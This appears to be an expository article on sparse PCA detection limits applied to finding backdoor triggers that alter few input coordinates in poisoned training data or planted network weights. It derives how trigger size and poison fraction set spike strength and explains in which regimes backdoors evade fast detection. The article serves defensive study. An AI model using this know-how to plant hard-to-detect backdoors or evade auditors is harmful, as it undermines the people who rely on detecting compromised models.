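# Sparse PCA hardness and the detection of backdoor triggers confined to few coordinates

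## Background: backdoors, hidden directions and two limits on detection

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Some triggers change only a few of the numbers that make up an input. Such a trigger can leave a faint trace in the training data or the model's weights, which then vary slightly more than they otherwise would along a direction that involves only a few coordinates. Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is the branch of statistics that studies such directions. There are two limits on detecting them, which are the minimum strength a trace needs for any test to detect it and the minimum it needs for any known fast test to do so. The second limit is higher than the first in a wide range of cases.

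### Backdoors and poisoned examples

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor in a US street-sign classifier, which classified a stop sign as a speed limit when a special sticker was on it. A common way to install a backdoor is data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In the simplest case, a poisoned example is an ordinary training example with the trigger added and the label changed to the attacker's target. During training, the model learns the association between trigger and label much as it learns any other regularity.

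A backdoor can be planted with few poisoned samples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. With 250 poisoned images, the networks still classified 92 to 93 percent of clean test images correctly, as networks trained on clean data do, but put about 90 percent of the images with the trigger into the attacker's category. Some of the triggers were a single pixel, such as a brown dot on a car that could pass for dirt. The poison fraction ε, the share of samples that are poisoned, depends on which images a defender inspects. Here it is about 5 percent within the target category and half a percent in the whole training set.

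A computer stores each of these photographs as a list of numbers, called coordinates. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has d = 3,072 coordinates. A trigger that covers nine pixels alters at most k = 27 of them, less than one percent of the total. NIST also lists triggers that an attacker blends into the image or spreads throughout it. For those, k may be close to d, in which case a detector cannot use sparsity to find them.

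### Covariance and its largest eigenvalue

The samples can be plotted as a cloud of points, with one axis for each coordinate. With two coordinates, the cloud is round if they vary equally and independently. If one tends to rise with the other, the cloud stretches into a tilted ellipse.

The d × d covariance matrix Σ describes this shape. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means, so the diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate. The variance of the cloud along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. If multiplying u by Σ only rescales it, so that Σu = λu, then u is an eigenvector of Σ and λ is its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is the variance along the longest axis of the cloud, and its eigenvector points along that axis. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) computes the eigenvectors of the samples' covariance matrix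 and keeps the few with the largest eigenvalues.

This works well when there are many more samples than coordinates, but it can fail completely when the two numbers are comparable. The covariance matrix of 3,072 coordinates has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and the small errors in estimating them add up. Suppose there are as many samples as coordinates and the true variance is 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues computed from the samples still spread from near 0 to about 4, so a real direction with variance 1.5 would not stand out. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that below a sharp threshold, no eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and the leading eigenvector of the sample matrix has vanishing correlation with the true one.

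Knowing that the direction is sparse can reduce the number of samples needed. According to Kumar and colleagues, roughly k log d samples can be enough if the direction involves only k coordinates, while the general problem needs a number proportional to d. However, someone still has to find out which k coordinates are involved.

### The sparse PCA detection problem

Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, state the problem in its standard form. A tester receives n independent samples with d coordinates each and has to decide between two hypotheses:

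- H₀: every sample comes from N(0, I).
- H₁: every sample comes from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is an unknown vector of length 1 with at most k non-zero entries.

N(0, Σ) is the Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The round cloud has covariance I, the identity matrix. The second hypothesis is the spiked covariance model. Its covariance matrix has largest eigenvalue 1 + θ, in the direction v, where θ is the spike strength. The variance in every perpendicular direction is 1.

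In the usual version, the k non-zero entries of v all have magnitude 1/√k. With k = 27 and θ = 1, the spike doubles the variance along v, but its effect on individual coordinates is small. The variance of each of the 27 coordinates rises from 1 to about 1.04, each of the 351 pairs among them gains a covariance of magnitude about 0.04, and the rest of the matrix is unchanged.

A tester who knew v would have an easy job: project the samples onto v and see whether the variance of the resulting n numbers is nearer to 1 or to 1 + θ. All the difficulty lies in the search. There are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine pixels out of 1,024. (If the tester knew that the trigger was a solid 3 by 3 square there would be only 900 positions to try, so the large number matters only for triggers whose layout nobody can guess.)

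Several tasks share the name sparse PCA. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) distinguishes between maximising uᵀΣu over sparse directions u for an arbitrary matrix Σ, estimating a sparse direction v from samples, and detecting a sparse spike. A defender can use detection to flag a dataset as suspect, and estimation, also called recovery, to find v and therefore the coordinates that the trigger touches. The sign of v stays unknown, because v and −v give the same covariance matrix.

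Detection is often easier than estimation. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, gives the example of a network containing a hidden, unusually dense group of vertices. In some regimes, counting all the connections shows that the group exists, but no known fast method can find its members. Estimation can also be the easier task. Tang, Han and Zhang (2026), in *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation*, construct problems in which a fast estimator gets close to the truth, in a suitable measure of distance, but fast detection is conjectured to be impossible. If the conjecture holds, no fast method can compute how far the estimate is from zero in that measure. Extending a limit on one task to the other therefore requires a separate argument.

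A test can err by raising a false alarm on clean data or by missing a spike that is there. For a blind guess, the probabilities of these two errors add up to 1. Strong detection means that this sum tends to zero as the problem grows, while weak detection means only that it stays below 1 by some fixed amount.

With as many samples as coordinates (n = d), a test based on total variance achieves weak detection but not strong detection. The test adds up the squares of all nd numbers. A spike raises the expected total by θn, and the total fluctuates randomly by about 1.4n. Both grow in proportion to n, so increasing n and d together does not make the spike easier to detect. At θ = 1 and large d, the two error rates of the best cut-off add up to about 0.72, so the verdict is correct about 64% of the time if clean and spiked data are equally likely. Even this accuracy depends on knowing the clean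 variance exactly, which someone inspecting a folder of photographs does not know.

### Two thresholds and the gap between them

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, here nd numbers. Computing the sample covariance matrix is polynomial because it takes about nd² multiplications. Trying every set of k coordinates takes longer than polynomial time when k grows with d, because the number of sets outgrows every fixed power. Theorists call any polynomial-time algorithm "fast", even one with a running time of d¹⁰, which would be useless in practice. It is therefore a strong statement to say that all polynomial-time tests fail.

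With n, d and k fixed, the two hypotheses produce such similar data at small spike strengths θ that no test can tell them apart, however long it runs. The statistical threshold is the spike strength above which some test succeeds, though that test may be an exhaustive search. The computational threshold is the spike strength below which no known polynomial-time test works. The range between the two thresholds is the statistical-computational gap, and the literature calls the zones below, inside and above it impossible, hard and easy. When k is at most about √n and well below √d, the best fast tests that Brennan and Bresler report need a spike about √k times as strong as the statistical threshold, logarithms aside. For k = 27, that is a factor of roughly five.

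Phrases such as "about" and "logarithms aside" have a precise form. Results on thresholds concern a sequence of ever larger problems, in which n, k and θ change with d according to some rule, and they compare orders of magnitude:

- a = O(b) means that a is at most a constant times b, a = Ω(b) that it is at least a constant times b, and a = Θ(b) that both hold.
- a = o(b) means that the ratio a/b tends to zero, and a = ω(b) that it tends to infinity. The looser a ≪ b says that a is smaller by more than minor factors.
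- A tilde, as in Õ(b), means that the comparison ignores powers of logarithms.

Such statements are weaker than they look when applied to a single dataset. The natural logarithm of 3,072 is about 8, so a factor that the tilde drops can exceed the fivefold gap just mentioned. The notation shows how the gap changes as problems grow, but whether a particular image dataset falls inside the gap depends on constants.

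The statistical threshold is proven, but the computational one reflects only the best algorithms found so far, and a better algorithm would lower it. Wein points out that an outright proof that no better algorithm exists would resolve the P versus NP question. The classical theory of NP-hardness does not help much either. Maximising uᵀΣu over sparse directions is NP-hard in general, but this concerns the worst possible matrix, while a detector faces random samples and only has to succeed on most of them. Much of the evidence for the gap between the thresholds comes from planted clique, the problem of detecting a fully connected group of vertices hidden in a random graph. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports no known polynomial-time algorithm for this problem once the group is much smaller than the square root of the number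 of vertices.

### Where a sparse spike may sit

The detection problem makes no mention of images or networks. What counts as a sample depends on where a defender looks.

| Place | One sample | n | d | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training data | one training example | examples under inspection | numbers per example | numbers that the trigger alters |
| Internal features | the features of one example | examples under inspection | features in the chosen layer | features that the trigger shifts |
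| Weights | the weight vector of one neuron | neurons in the layer | inputs to each neuron | inputs on which v is non-zero |

In the raw data, k has its most direct meaning, but real photographs are nothing like a round Gaussian cloud. Lighting, background and many other factors make them vary more in some directions than in others, and a trigger has to stand out against that variation. Tran and colleagues ran their detection method, which looks along the direction of greatest variance, directly on the input images and found the signal too weak.

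They had much more success with a network's internal features, the numbers that its later layers compute from an image. When they added planes with a trigger to the images labelled as birds, the largest singular value of the features, which measures spread along the longest axis, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The network had amplified the trigger, presumably because the trigger predicts the label so well. Ordinary PCA finds this spike. The spike need not be sparse, though, because a trigger on one pixel may shift many features at once, and a strong, dense spike falls outside the hard zone of sparse PCA.

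A backdoor can also be planted in a network's weights without any poisoned data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers a network with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. Each neuron's weight vector is drawn from N(0, I) in the honest version and from N(0, I + θvvᵀ) in the backdoored version, where v is a sparse vector known only to the attacker. A defender who reads all the weights has exactly the n samples of the detection problem, one for each neuron. The Gaussian model is exact here because the training procedure itself specifies the clean distribution, which also gives the defender a perfect clean reference.

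## How a trigger on few coordinates becomes a sparse spike

In a backdoored random network, the attacker inserts the sparse spike deliberately. In poisoned training data, the spike arises because the attacker makes the same small change to some examples but not others, which adds variance. No data is drawn from a spiked distribution. A short calculation gives the size of the added variance.

### The additive trigger model

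Write each sample as

x = z + bδv.

Here z is the clean sample, with distribution N(0, I). The switch b equals 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, independently of z. The vector v has length 1 and at most k non-zero entries, and δ is the size of the trigger. When b = 1, the sample x is z plus the trigger δv. A defender sees x but not b or v.

Theorists of backdoors already use this model. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, start from standard Gaussian data, add a multiple of a fixed unit vector to a fraction of the samples and flip their labels. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, allow two classes with different means and a general covariance matrix. They also compared the model with photographs from two CIFAR-10 categories, at a poison fraction of 5 percent. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, gave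 similar results on the photographs and on Gaussian data substituted for them. This gives the model some support, but they were studying how well a classifier learns the trigger, and a detection test could be much more sensitive to departures from the Gaussian assumption.

Neither of these works requires v to be sparse. The sparse version comes from statistics. In *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014) study a population of two Gaussian groups whose means differ in only a few variables. They ask whether there are two groups and which variables separate them. A defender asks the same questions when the groups are "clean" and "poisoned".

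### From a shift to a spike

The mean of a sample is E[x] = E[z] + E[b]δv = εδv, so poisoning moves the average slightly in the direction of the trigger. For the covariance, z and b are independent, so their contributions add. The clean part contributes I. The trigger part is random only through b, so it contributes Var(b)δ²vvᵀ. Since b² = b, Var(b) = ε − ε² = ε(1 − ε). Therefore

Cov(x) = I + ε(1 − ε)δ²vvᵀ, which means that θ = ε(1 − ε)δ².

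Tran and colleagues derive a more general formula for any two populations whose means differ by a vector Δ. The covariance of the mixture is the weighted average of the two covariances plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. The trigger model is the special case in which both covariances are I and Δ = δv.

A defender who knows the clean average can also test directly for the mean shift, which sparse PCA ignores.

Poisoned data has the same covariance as the spiked model but a different distribution. In the spiked model, projecting the samples onto v gives a single bell curve with variance 1 + θ. In the trigger model, it gives two bell curves, each with variance 1, a large one centred at 0 and a small one centred at δ. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Curse of Heterogeneity*, point out that algorithms for sparse PCA can also detect such mixtures, so mixture detection is the easier of the two problems. This is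 plausible because the usual tests depend very little on the Gaussian assumption. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, require only that the sample variance along a given direction differ from the true variance by no more than is typical of Gaussian-like data.

A proof that sparse PCA is hard does not by itself show that poisoned data is hard to recognise, because a fast test might exploit the lopsided shape of the mixture, which a Gaussian spike lacks. Showing that would require an argument about the mixture itself.

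### The size of the spike

Suppose the trigger moves each of its k coordinates by a standard deviations. Then δv has k non-zero entries of magnitude a, its squared length is δ² = ka², and

θ = ε(1 − ε)ka².

If the shifts are unequal, the sum of their squares replaces ka². If they are equal and all positive, every non-zero entry of v is 1/√k. Brennan and Bresler call this version of the problem uniform biased sparse PCA.

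The shift a matters most because the spike is proportional to a², so halving a reduces the spike to a quarter. For a given a, widening the trigger increases the spike in proportion to k without making any single coordinate more conspicuous, since the variance of each affected coordinate stays at 1 + ε(1 − ε)a². The spike is nearly proportional to the poison fraction ε while ε is small. The factor ε(1 − ε) peaks at ε = 1/2 and returns to zero at ε = 1, where every sample has moved by the same amount and only the mean shift remains.

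Poisoning can leave very little trace in the covariance of the raw data, because a small ε multiplies the square of δ, which may also be small. Granziol and Flynn reach a similar conclusion by another route, arguing that poisoning should not add an outlying eigenvalue to this covariance if the attacker alters few examples and the alteration is small compared with the class averages.

For example, a defender might inspect n = 5,000 images of one class, each with d = 3,072 coordinates. The trigger changes k = 9 of these, such as all three colour values of three pixels or one colour value of nine pixels. The poison fraction is 5 percent, or 250 images. These numbers follow the experiments of Tran and colleagues, except that they added 250 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones, which made their fraction 4.8 percent. With these values, θ = 0.05 × 0.95 × 9 × a² = 0.4275a².

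| Shift a, in standard deviations | Trigger size δ | Spike strength θ | Variance of each affected coordinate | Clean images nearer to the poisoned centre along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 18% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 7% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.19 | 0.1% |

In CIFAR-10, a coordinate's standard deviation is roughly a quarter of the range from darkest to brightest, so a = 2 is about half the range.

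The last column concerns picking out the poisoned images, which is a different task from detecting that the dataset is poisoned. Suppose the defender knows v and δ, and flags every image whose projection onto v is more than halfway from 0 to δ. At a = 1 this catches about 233 of the 250 poisoned images but also flags about 317 clean ones, so more than half of the flagged images are clean. The same defender would still be sure that the dataset is poisoned, because the variance of 5,000 clean projections fluctuates by only about √(2/n) = 0.02, and the spike of 0.43 is more than twenty times as large. Verzelen and Arias-Castro point out that, in general, detection works at much smaller separations than sorting individual samples does.

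The formula also shows why inspecting one class at a time works better. In the full training set of 50,000 images, the same 250 poisoned images are half a percent of the total. Even if all ten classes had the same clean distribution, θ would fall from 0.43 to about 0.045, while the random error in a variance would fall only from 0.02 to 0.006. The spike would then be about seven times the error instead of twenty-one times, because the additional clean images dilute the spike more than they reduce the error.

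### Fewer directions to consider, but a harder search

All these comparisons assume that the defender knows v. A defender who does not know it must search many directions, and some will show a high variance by chance. The more directions there are, the higher the largest chance variance will be.

When the direction is unrestricted, some directions have more variance by chance than the spike has, as in the earlier example with n = d. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard result that, for pure noise, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is close to (1 + √(d/n))². In the worked instance this is about 3.2, so a trigger direction with variance 1.43 does not stand out from directions whose variance is high by chance.

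Sparsity rules out nearly all of these directions. Fan and colleagues count 2ᵏ × "d choose k" sparse directions with entries of equal magnitude, one for each choice of k coordinates (the support of v) and their signs. Treating v and −v as one direction leaves about 1.7 × 10²⁸ in the worked instance. The largest chance variance grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of this number, and the natural logarithm is only 65. A standard tail bound shows that in clean data, with 95 percent probability, none of these directions has a sample variance above about 1.26, so a trigger direction at 1.43 now stands out. The same logarithm explains the estimate that roughly k log d samples can be enough, because the logarithm of "d choose k" is at most k log(ed/k), where e ≈ 2.718.

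Sparsity therefore helps the defender statistically by narrowing the set of candidate directions, but it doesn't provide a quick way to search that set. The worked instance has 6.6 × 10²⁵ possible supports.

The difficulty comes entirely from sampling noise. A defender who had the exact covariance matrix could find the support by picking out the k diagonal entries above 1. *The Sparse Principal Component of a Constant-rank Matrix* (2013) gives a polynomial-time method for finding the best sparse direction of a matrix that is the identity plus a term of fixed rank, such as I + θvvᵀ. A covariance matrix computed from 5,000 noisy images does not have this form.

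Shortcuts are also hard to find because the defender knows neither which images are poisoned nor which coordinates are affected, and has to find both together. At a = 1, a defender who knew which 250 images were poisoned could compare their average with that of the rest. The nine affected coordinates would differ by 1, with a random error of only about 0.065, so they would be obvious. A defender who knew the nine coordinates could confirm the poisoning just as easily. *Computational Lower Bounds in Latent Models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) finds the same pattern in sparse clustering, the problem of sorting samples into groups that differ in few features. Fast methods need enough additional signal to find the relevant features before knowing the groups. With unlimited computation, enough to find them after knowing the groups is sufficient.

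### When exhaustive search counts as fast

For each set of k coordinates, an exhaustive search computes the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding k × k block of the sample covariance matrix, and it keeps the highest value. Each block takes only about k³ operations, but there are "d choose k" blocks, which is close to dᵏ/k! for small k.

If k is fixed, the work of exhaustive search is polynomial in d. With k = 9, doubling the number of coordinates multiplies the work by about 2⁹ = 512, whether d is three thousand or three billion. Exhaustive search then counts as a fast algorithm in complexity theory, so a theorem that rules out all polynomial-time tests cannot apply when the statistical signal is strong enough for the search to succeed.

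With d = 3,072, a machine that checks a billion sets per second takes about an hour to finish the search for k = 4, 26 days for k = 5, 37 years for k = 6 and about two billion years for k = 9.

The hardness theory therefore concerns sequences of problems in which k grows with d, typically as a power k = dᵅ. The number of supports is at least (d/k)ᵏ, so it then grows faster than any fixed power of d. With k = √d, which is about 55 here, there are more than 10¹¹⁸ supports. If k grows only like log d, the number still outgrows every polynomial, but barely. Berthet and Rigollet allow k up to d^0.49 and remark that any exponent below one half would also work.

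Ding and colleagues give an alternative to exhaustive search that searches over smaller sets of ℓ coordinates and uses the best of these to find the rest of the support. Setting ℓ = 1 means looking at the variance of each coordinate separately, and ℓ = k is the full search. When n is proportional to d and the spike is a little too weak for ordinary PCA, their method takes roughly exp(k²/d) time for k between √d and d, compared with roughly exp(k) for the full search. At that spike strength, the problem becomes hard only once k is well above √d, but for weaker spikes it becomes hard at smaller k.

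A single dataset does not belong to any particular sequence. Nine coordinates out of 3,072 could be the case k = 9 in a sequence where k never changes, or the case k = d^0.27 in one where it grows. The theory implies hardness only in the growing case, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two. Constants add to the uncertainty. For k = 9, d = 3,072 and error rates of 5 percent, Berthet and Rigollet's theorem requires about 28,000 samples to guarantee that exhaustive search works, more than five times as many as the worked instance has. The search may well succeed with fewer, since such constants are usually larger than necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

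### What the model assumes

The formula for θ and the link to sparse PCA rest on several assumptions about the data and the trigger:

- The coordinates of a clean sample are independent and, after rescaling, all have variance 1. The trigger is then the only source of correlation.
- The clean variation is Gaussian.
- The trigger is additive. Every poisoned sample receives the same vector δv, whatever it looked like before.
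- The support of v is unknown and has no structure, so that any k coordinates are as likely as any others. The tests do usually take k itself as known, which Verzelen and Arias-Castro consider a mild assumption.
- Apart from the trigger, poisoned samples have the same distribution as clean ones. When an attacker labels planes as birds, the two groups also differ by everything that distinguishes an average plane from an average bird, and that difference is not sparse.
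- The poison fraction does not shrink as the dataset grows. Verzelen and Arias-Castro keep the share of each group away from zero and treat a vanishing share as a separate problem, which they call contamination. Even and colleagues go further and assume groups of similar size, whereas the poisoned group in the worked instance is one nineteenth the size of the clean one.

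## What exhaustive search and fast tests can detect

The tests below all start from the sample covariance matrix Σ̂, the average of xxᵀ over the n samples. Each test computes a single number from Σ̂ and raises an alarm if it exceeds a cut-off. Noise raises this number even in clean data, so the cut-off has to allow for that. A spike becomes detectable when it raises the number by more than noise does.

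### Exhaustive search

The most thorough test is the exhaustive search described earlier, which compares the largest eigenvalue over all k × k blocks of Σ̂ with a threshold. Berthet and Rigollet (2012) derive this threshold in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*.

If there is a spike, one of the blocks includes every nonzero coordinate of v, so the result is at least the sample variance along v. That variance is 1 + θ, with a relative error of about √(2/n).

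For clean data, the proof must show that no block has a large eigenvalue by chance. It uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

- **One direction.** Along a fixed unit vector, the sample variance of clean data exceeds 1 + 2√(t/n) + 2t/n with probability at most e⁻ᵗ, for any t > 0.
- **One block.** A block contains infinitely many directions, but 9ᵏ of them can stand in for the rest if the allowed excess doubles. The block's largest eigenvalue therefore exceeds 1 + 4√(t/n) + 4t/n with probability at most 9ᵏe⁻ᵗ.
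- **All blocks.** There are "d choose k" blocks, which is at most (ed/k)ᵏ. The probability that any of them exceeds the limit is at most (9ed/k)ᵏe⁻ᵗ. This equals a chosen error rate δ when t = k log(9ed/k) + log(1/δ).

The excess in clean data is thus of order √(k log(d/k)/n), and exhaustive search works once θ is larger than a constant times this.

For k = 9, d = 3,072, n = 5,000 and error rates of 5 percent, the theorem guarantees success when θ is above 0.68. The theorem behind the earlier figure of 28,000 samples has larger constants because it also covers non-Gaussian data. If all non-zero entries of v have the same magnitude, a direct count gives a lower threshold. The search then covers only the 1.7 × 10²⁸ directions counted earlier, whose sample variances in clean data stay below about 1.26. With θ = 0.30, the sample variance along v exceeds that cut-off 95 percent of the time.

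### Why no test can do much better

Berthet and Rigollet also prove a lower bound that applies to every test, however slow. Suppose that the support of v is a random set of k coordinates and that every non-zero entry is 1/√k. The tester knows this, but not which set was drawn. Let L be the likelihood ratio, the probability density of the observed data with a spike, averaged over all possible supports, divided by its density without one. On clean data, L has mean 1. If its variance is small, L is close to 1 for almost every clean dataset, so any event the tester could observe has almost the same probability under both hypotheses. The two error rates of any test then add up to at least 1 − ½√Var(L).

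Squaring an average over supports gives an average over pairs of supports. For two independent random supports that share R coordinates, the pair contributes (1 − θ²R²/k²)^(−n/2). Therefore

Var(L) = E[(1 − θ²R²/k²)^(−n/2)] − 1.

Pairs of supports with no shared coordinate contribute exactly 1 and add nothing to the variance. Almost all pairs are like this when k is well below √d, because two random supports share k²/d coordinates on average (0.026 in the worked instance). Identical supports contribute about exp(nθ²/2), which can be very large, but they occur with probability of only about exp(−k log(d/k)). The exponentials balance when θ is of order √(k log(d/k)/n), the same order as for exhaustive search.

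The full proof must also handle partial overlaps. It gives a lower bound of order √(k log(1 + Cd/k²)/n) for some constant C. This matches exhaustive search up to constants when k is at most a fixed power of d below one half, such as d^0.49. Brennan and Bresler credit Cai, Ma and Wu with extending the lower bound to all k up to d, up to logarithmic factors.

Evaluating the formula for Var(L) directly in the worked instance with θ = 0.15 gives a variance of about 0.12, so the error rates of any test add up to at least 0.82. The statistical threshold for nine coordinates and 5,000 samples is therefore between θ = 0.15, where every test is little better than guessing, and θ = 0.30, where exhaustive search works.

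### The largest diagonal entry

The simplest fast test, from Johnstone and Lu, computes the sample variance of each coordinate and takes the largest. A spike raises the variance of at least one coordinate by θ/k or more, because the squares of its k entries add up to 1 and so at least one square is 1/k or larger. In clean data, the largest of d sample variances exceeds 1 by roughly 2√(log d/n). The test works when θ/k is larger than this, so its threshold for θ is of order k√(log d/n).

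The diagonal test needs only nd multiplications, about 15 million in the worked instance, and takes a computer a fraction of a second. Its threshold is about √k times that of exhaustive search because it uses so little of the matrix. The spike changes each of the k² entries in one block by an amount of magnitude θ/k. Exhaustive search combines all of these entries, while the diagonal test uses only the k on the diagonal, one at a time.

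### Covariance thresholding and the semidefinite relaxation

*Covariance thresholding* uses the other entries too. *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* (2013) proposed the method, and Deshpande and Montanari later refined it:

1. Set the diagonal of Σ̂ to zero.
2. Move every other entry towards zero by a fixed amount z, and set it to zero if its magnitude is below z.
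3. Compute the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix.

In the worked example with a shift of one standard deviation (θ = 0.43), each of the 36 pairs of affected coordinates has a covariance of 0.048. The noise in an off-diagonal entry has standard deviation 1/√n = 0.014. Among 4.7 million pairs, about 3,700 reach a magnitude of 0.048 by chance, so most of the largest entries would be false positives. However, the false positives are spread over the whole matrix, while the 36 true entries all lie in the same nine rows and columns and so produce a large eigenvalue.

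The best choice of z = τ/√n balances two effects. Shrinking subtracts z from each of the k² entries of the spike, which lowers the spike's eigenvalue by about kτ/√n. It also lowers the largest eigenvalue of the noise, which starts at order √(d/n) when n is at least of order d and falls roughly like exp(−cτ²) for some constant c. The noise eigenvalue drops below the loss in the spike's eigenvalue when τ² is of order log(d/k²), so the threshold is about k√(log(2 + d/k²)/n), the form given in *Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding* (Novikov, 2023). For small k this is close to the diagonal test's threshold, but when k is close to √d the logarithm is only a constant.

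Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, derive the exact threshold when k/√n and d/n both tend to constants. They allow any odd function that meets mild conditions to replace the shrinking step. The best function detects weaker spikes than the ordinary largest eigenvalue does at every k/√n, though the advantage vanishes as this ratio grows. Their numerical calculations suggest that simple shrinking is almost as good. To set z in practice, they propose choosing the value that makes the top eigenvalue stand out most clearly from the rest.

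The *semidefinite relaxation* is an easier version of the problem that exhaustive search solves. Maximising uᵀΣ̂u over k-sparse unit vectors u is the same as maximising the trace of Σ̂Z over the matrices Z = uuᵀ. These matrices have trace 1, rank one and no negative eigenvalues, and the magnitudes of their entries add up to at most k. The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the limit on this sum as its only sparsity condition. The resulting problem is convex, and standard solvers can solve it in polynomial time.

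The relaxation allows more candidates than exhaustive search, so its maximum is at least as high and it responds to every spike that exhaustive search does. But its maximum is also higher on clean data. Berthet and Rigollet show that, for any z, the maximum is at most kz plus the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ after shrinking by z. If z is just above the largest off-diagonal noise, shrinking removes it all and the maximum is at most about 1 + kz. This proves a threshold of order k√(log d/n), no better than the diagonal test. Novikov cites a later proof that the relaxation matches covariance thresholding.

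The relaxation is much slower, however. Berthet and Rigollet quote a running time of order kd³√(n log d). If the hidden constant is 1, the worked instance would take about 14 hours at a billion operations per second. They also suggest a faster test that minimises their upper bound over z, and in their simulations it did much better than the largest diagonal entry.

The relaxation's extra running time does bring some protection against tampering. According to Novikov, the relaxation still recovers v after an adversary makes small changes to the data matrix, while some small changes defeat the diagonal test, covariance thresholding and ordinary PCA. Stronger tampering can defeat every test. Berthet and Rigollet consider an adversary who can alter each entry of Σ̂ by √(log d/n), about the size of the largest random errors. This adversary can add half a spike to a clean matrix or remove half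 of the spike from a poisoned one, which makes the two identical. No test can then detect a spike weaker than about 2k√(log d/n), and exhaustive search loses its advantage over the fast tests.

### The largest eigenvalue and the trace

The largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix Σ̂ takes no account of sparsity. With γ = d/n, its clean value for large n and d is the (1 + √γ)² given earlier. Ding and colleagues also state where it settles with a spike stronger than √γ:

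(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) = 1 + γ + θ + γ/θ.

This expression is smallest at θ = √γ, where it equals (1 + √γ)². A spike therefore raises the limit of the largest eigenvalue exactly when θ exceeds √(d/n). Below that strength, the limit is the same as in clean data.

In the worked example, the threshold √(d/n) is 0.78 and the largest eigenvalue is 3.18 on clean data. A trigger with a shift of two standard deviations has θ = 1.7 and raises that eigenvalue to 3.68, an increase that is easy to see. By a formula from Feldman and colleagues, the squared correlation between the leading eigenvector and the trigger direction v is then 0.58, so the eigenvector also points roughly towards the trigger. According to Ding and colleagues, no test can achieve strong detection below √(d/n) when v is drawn at random from all directions, so any improvement on this threshold has to come from sparsity.

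The total-variance test described earlier uses the trace of Σ̂. Its signal-to-noise ratio is θ√(n/(2d)), which equals 1/√2 at the eigenvalue threshold θ = √(d/n). The test therefore achieves weak detection at spike strengths where the largest eigenvalue is uninformative, but it achieves strong detection only when θ is far above that threshold. When n and d are proportional and θ is a constant, weak detection is easy at every sparsity level, so "hard" below refers to strong detection. In the worked instance, at θ = 0.43, the ratio is 0.39 and the test's error rates add up to about 0.85.

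### The map of impossible, hard and easy

If n and d grow in proportion, the thresholds fit on a simple map. Write k = dᵃ for the sparsity and θ = dᵇ for the spike strength, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. Up to logarithms, Wein gives these regions for recovering v, and the same boundaries apply to strong detection:

- **Impossible:** b is below (a − 1)/2. This line rises from −1/2 at a = 0 to 0 at a = 1.
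- **Easy:** b is above a − 1/2 or above 0. This boundary also starts from −1/2 at a = 0, but it rises twice as steeply, reaches 0 at a = 1/2 and then stays flat.
- **Hard:** b is in the triangle between the two boundaries.

The boundary of the easy region bends at a = 1/2, which means k ≈ √n. To the left of the bend, the diagonal test and covariance thresholding are the best fast tests, and their threshold of about k/√n rises with k. At k ≈ √n it reaches order 1, the same order as √(d/n). To the right of the bend, the largest eigenvalue is at least as good, and its threshold does not depend on k. Fast tests then gain almost nothing from sparsity, while exhaustive search still does. (If n and d are not proportional, the two thresholds cross at about k = √d.)

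The hard region is widest at the bend, where the fast tests need a spike about d^(1/4) times as strong as exhaustive search does. It narrows to nothing at both ends. At the left end, k is bounded, so exhaustive search runs in polynomial time. At the right end, k is proportional to d, and *Approximation Bounds for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2012) shows that another semidefinite relaxation detects spikes within a constant factor of the optimum.

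For detection, the right half of the map also depends on the signs of v. Suppose a trigger brightens every pixel it touches, so that all non-zero entries of v equal 1/√k. A tester can add up the coordinates of each sample and measure the variance of the total. After rescaling, this variance is 1 + θk/d, with a random error of √(2/n), so the test works when θ is well above d/(k√n). For k well above √d, this threshold is lower than √(d/n), and part of the hard region becomes easy. If the signs are random, they cancel in the total and the test is useless. It would also do badly on photographs, whose overall brightness varies a lot even without a trigger.

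In 2025, Wein still knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for the hard region. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, from September 2026, also refers to these gaps, but its algorithm solves a different problem. For a fixed matrix, it produces either a high-variance direction on somewhat more than k coordinates or a certificate of the kind a semidefinite relaxation provides. Planted clique and low-degree polynomials give reasons to think that no fast test can work in the hard region.

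### Algorithms that trade time for sensitivity

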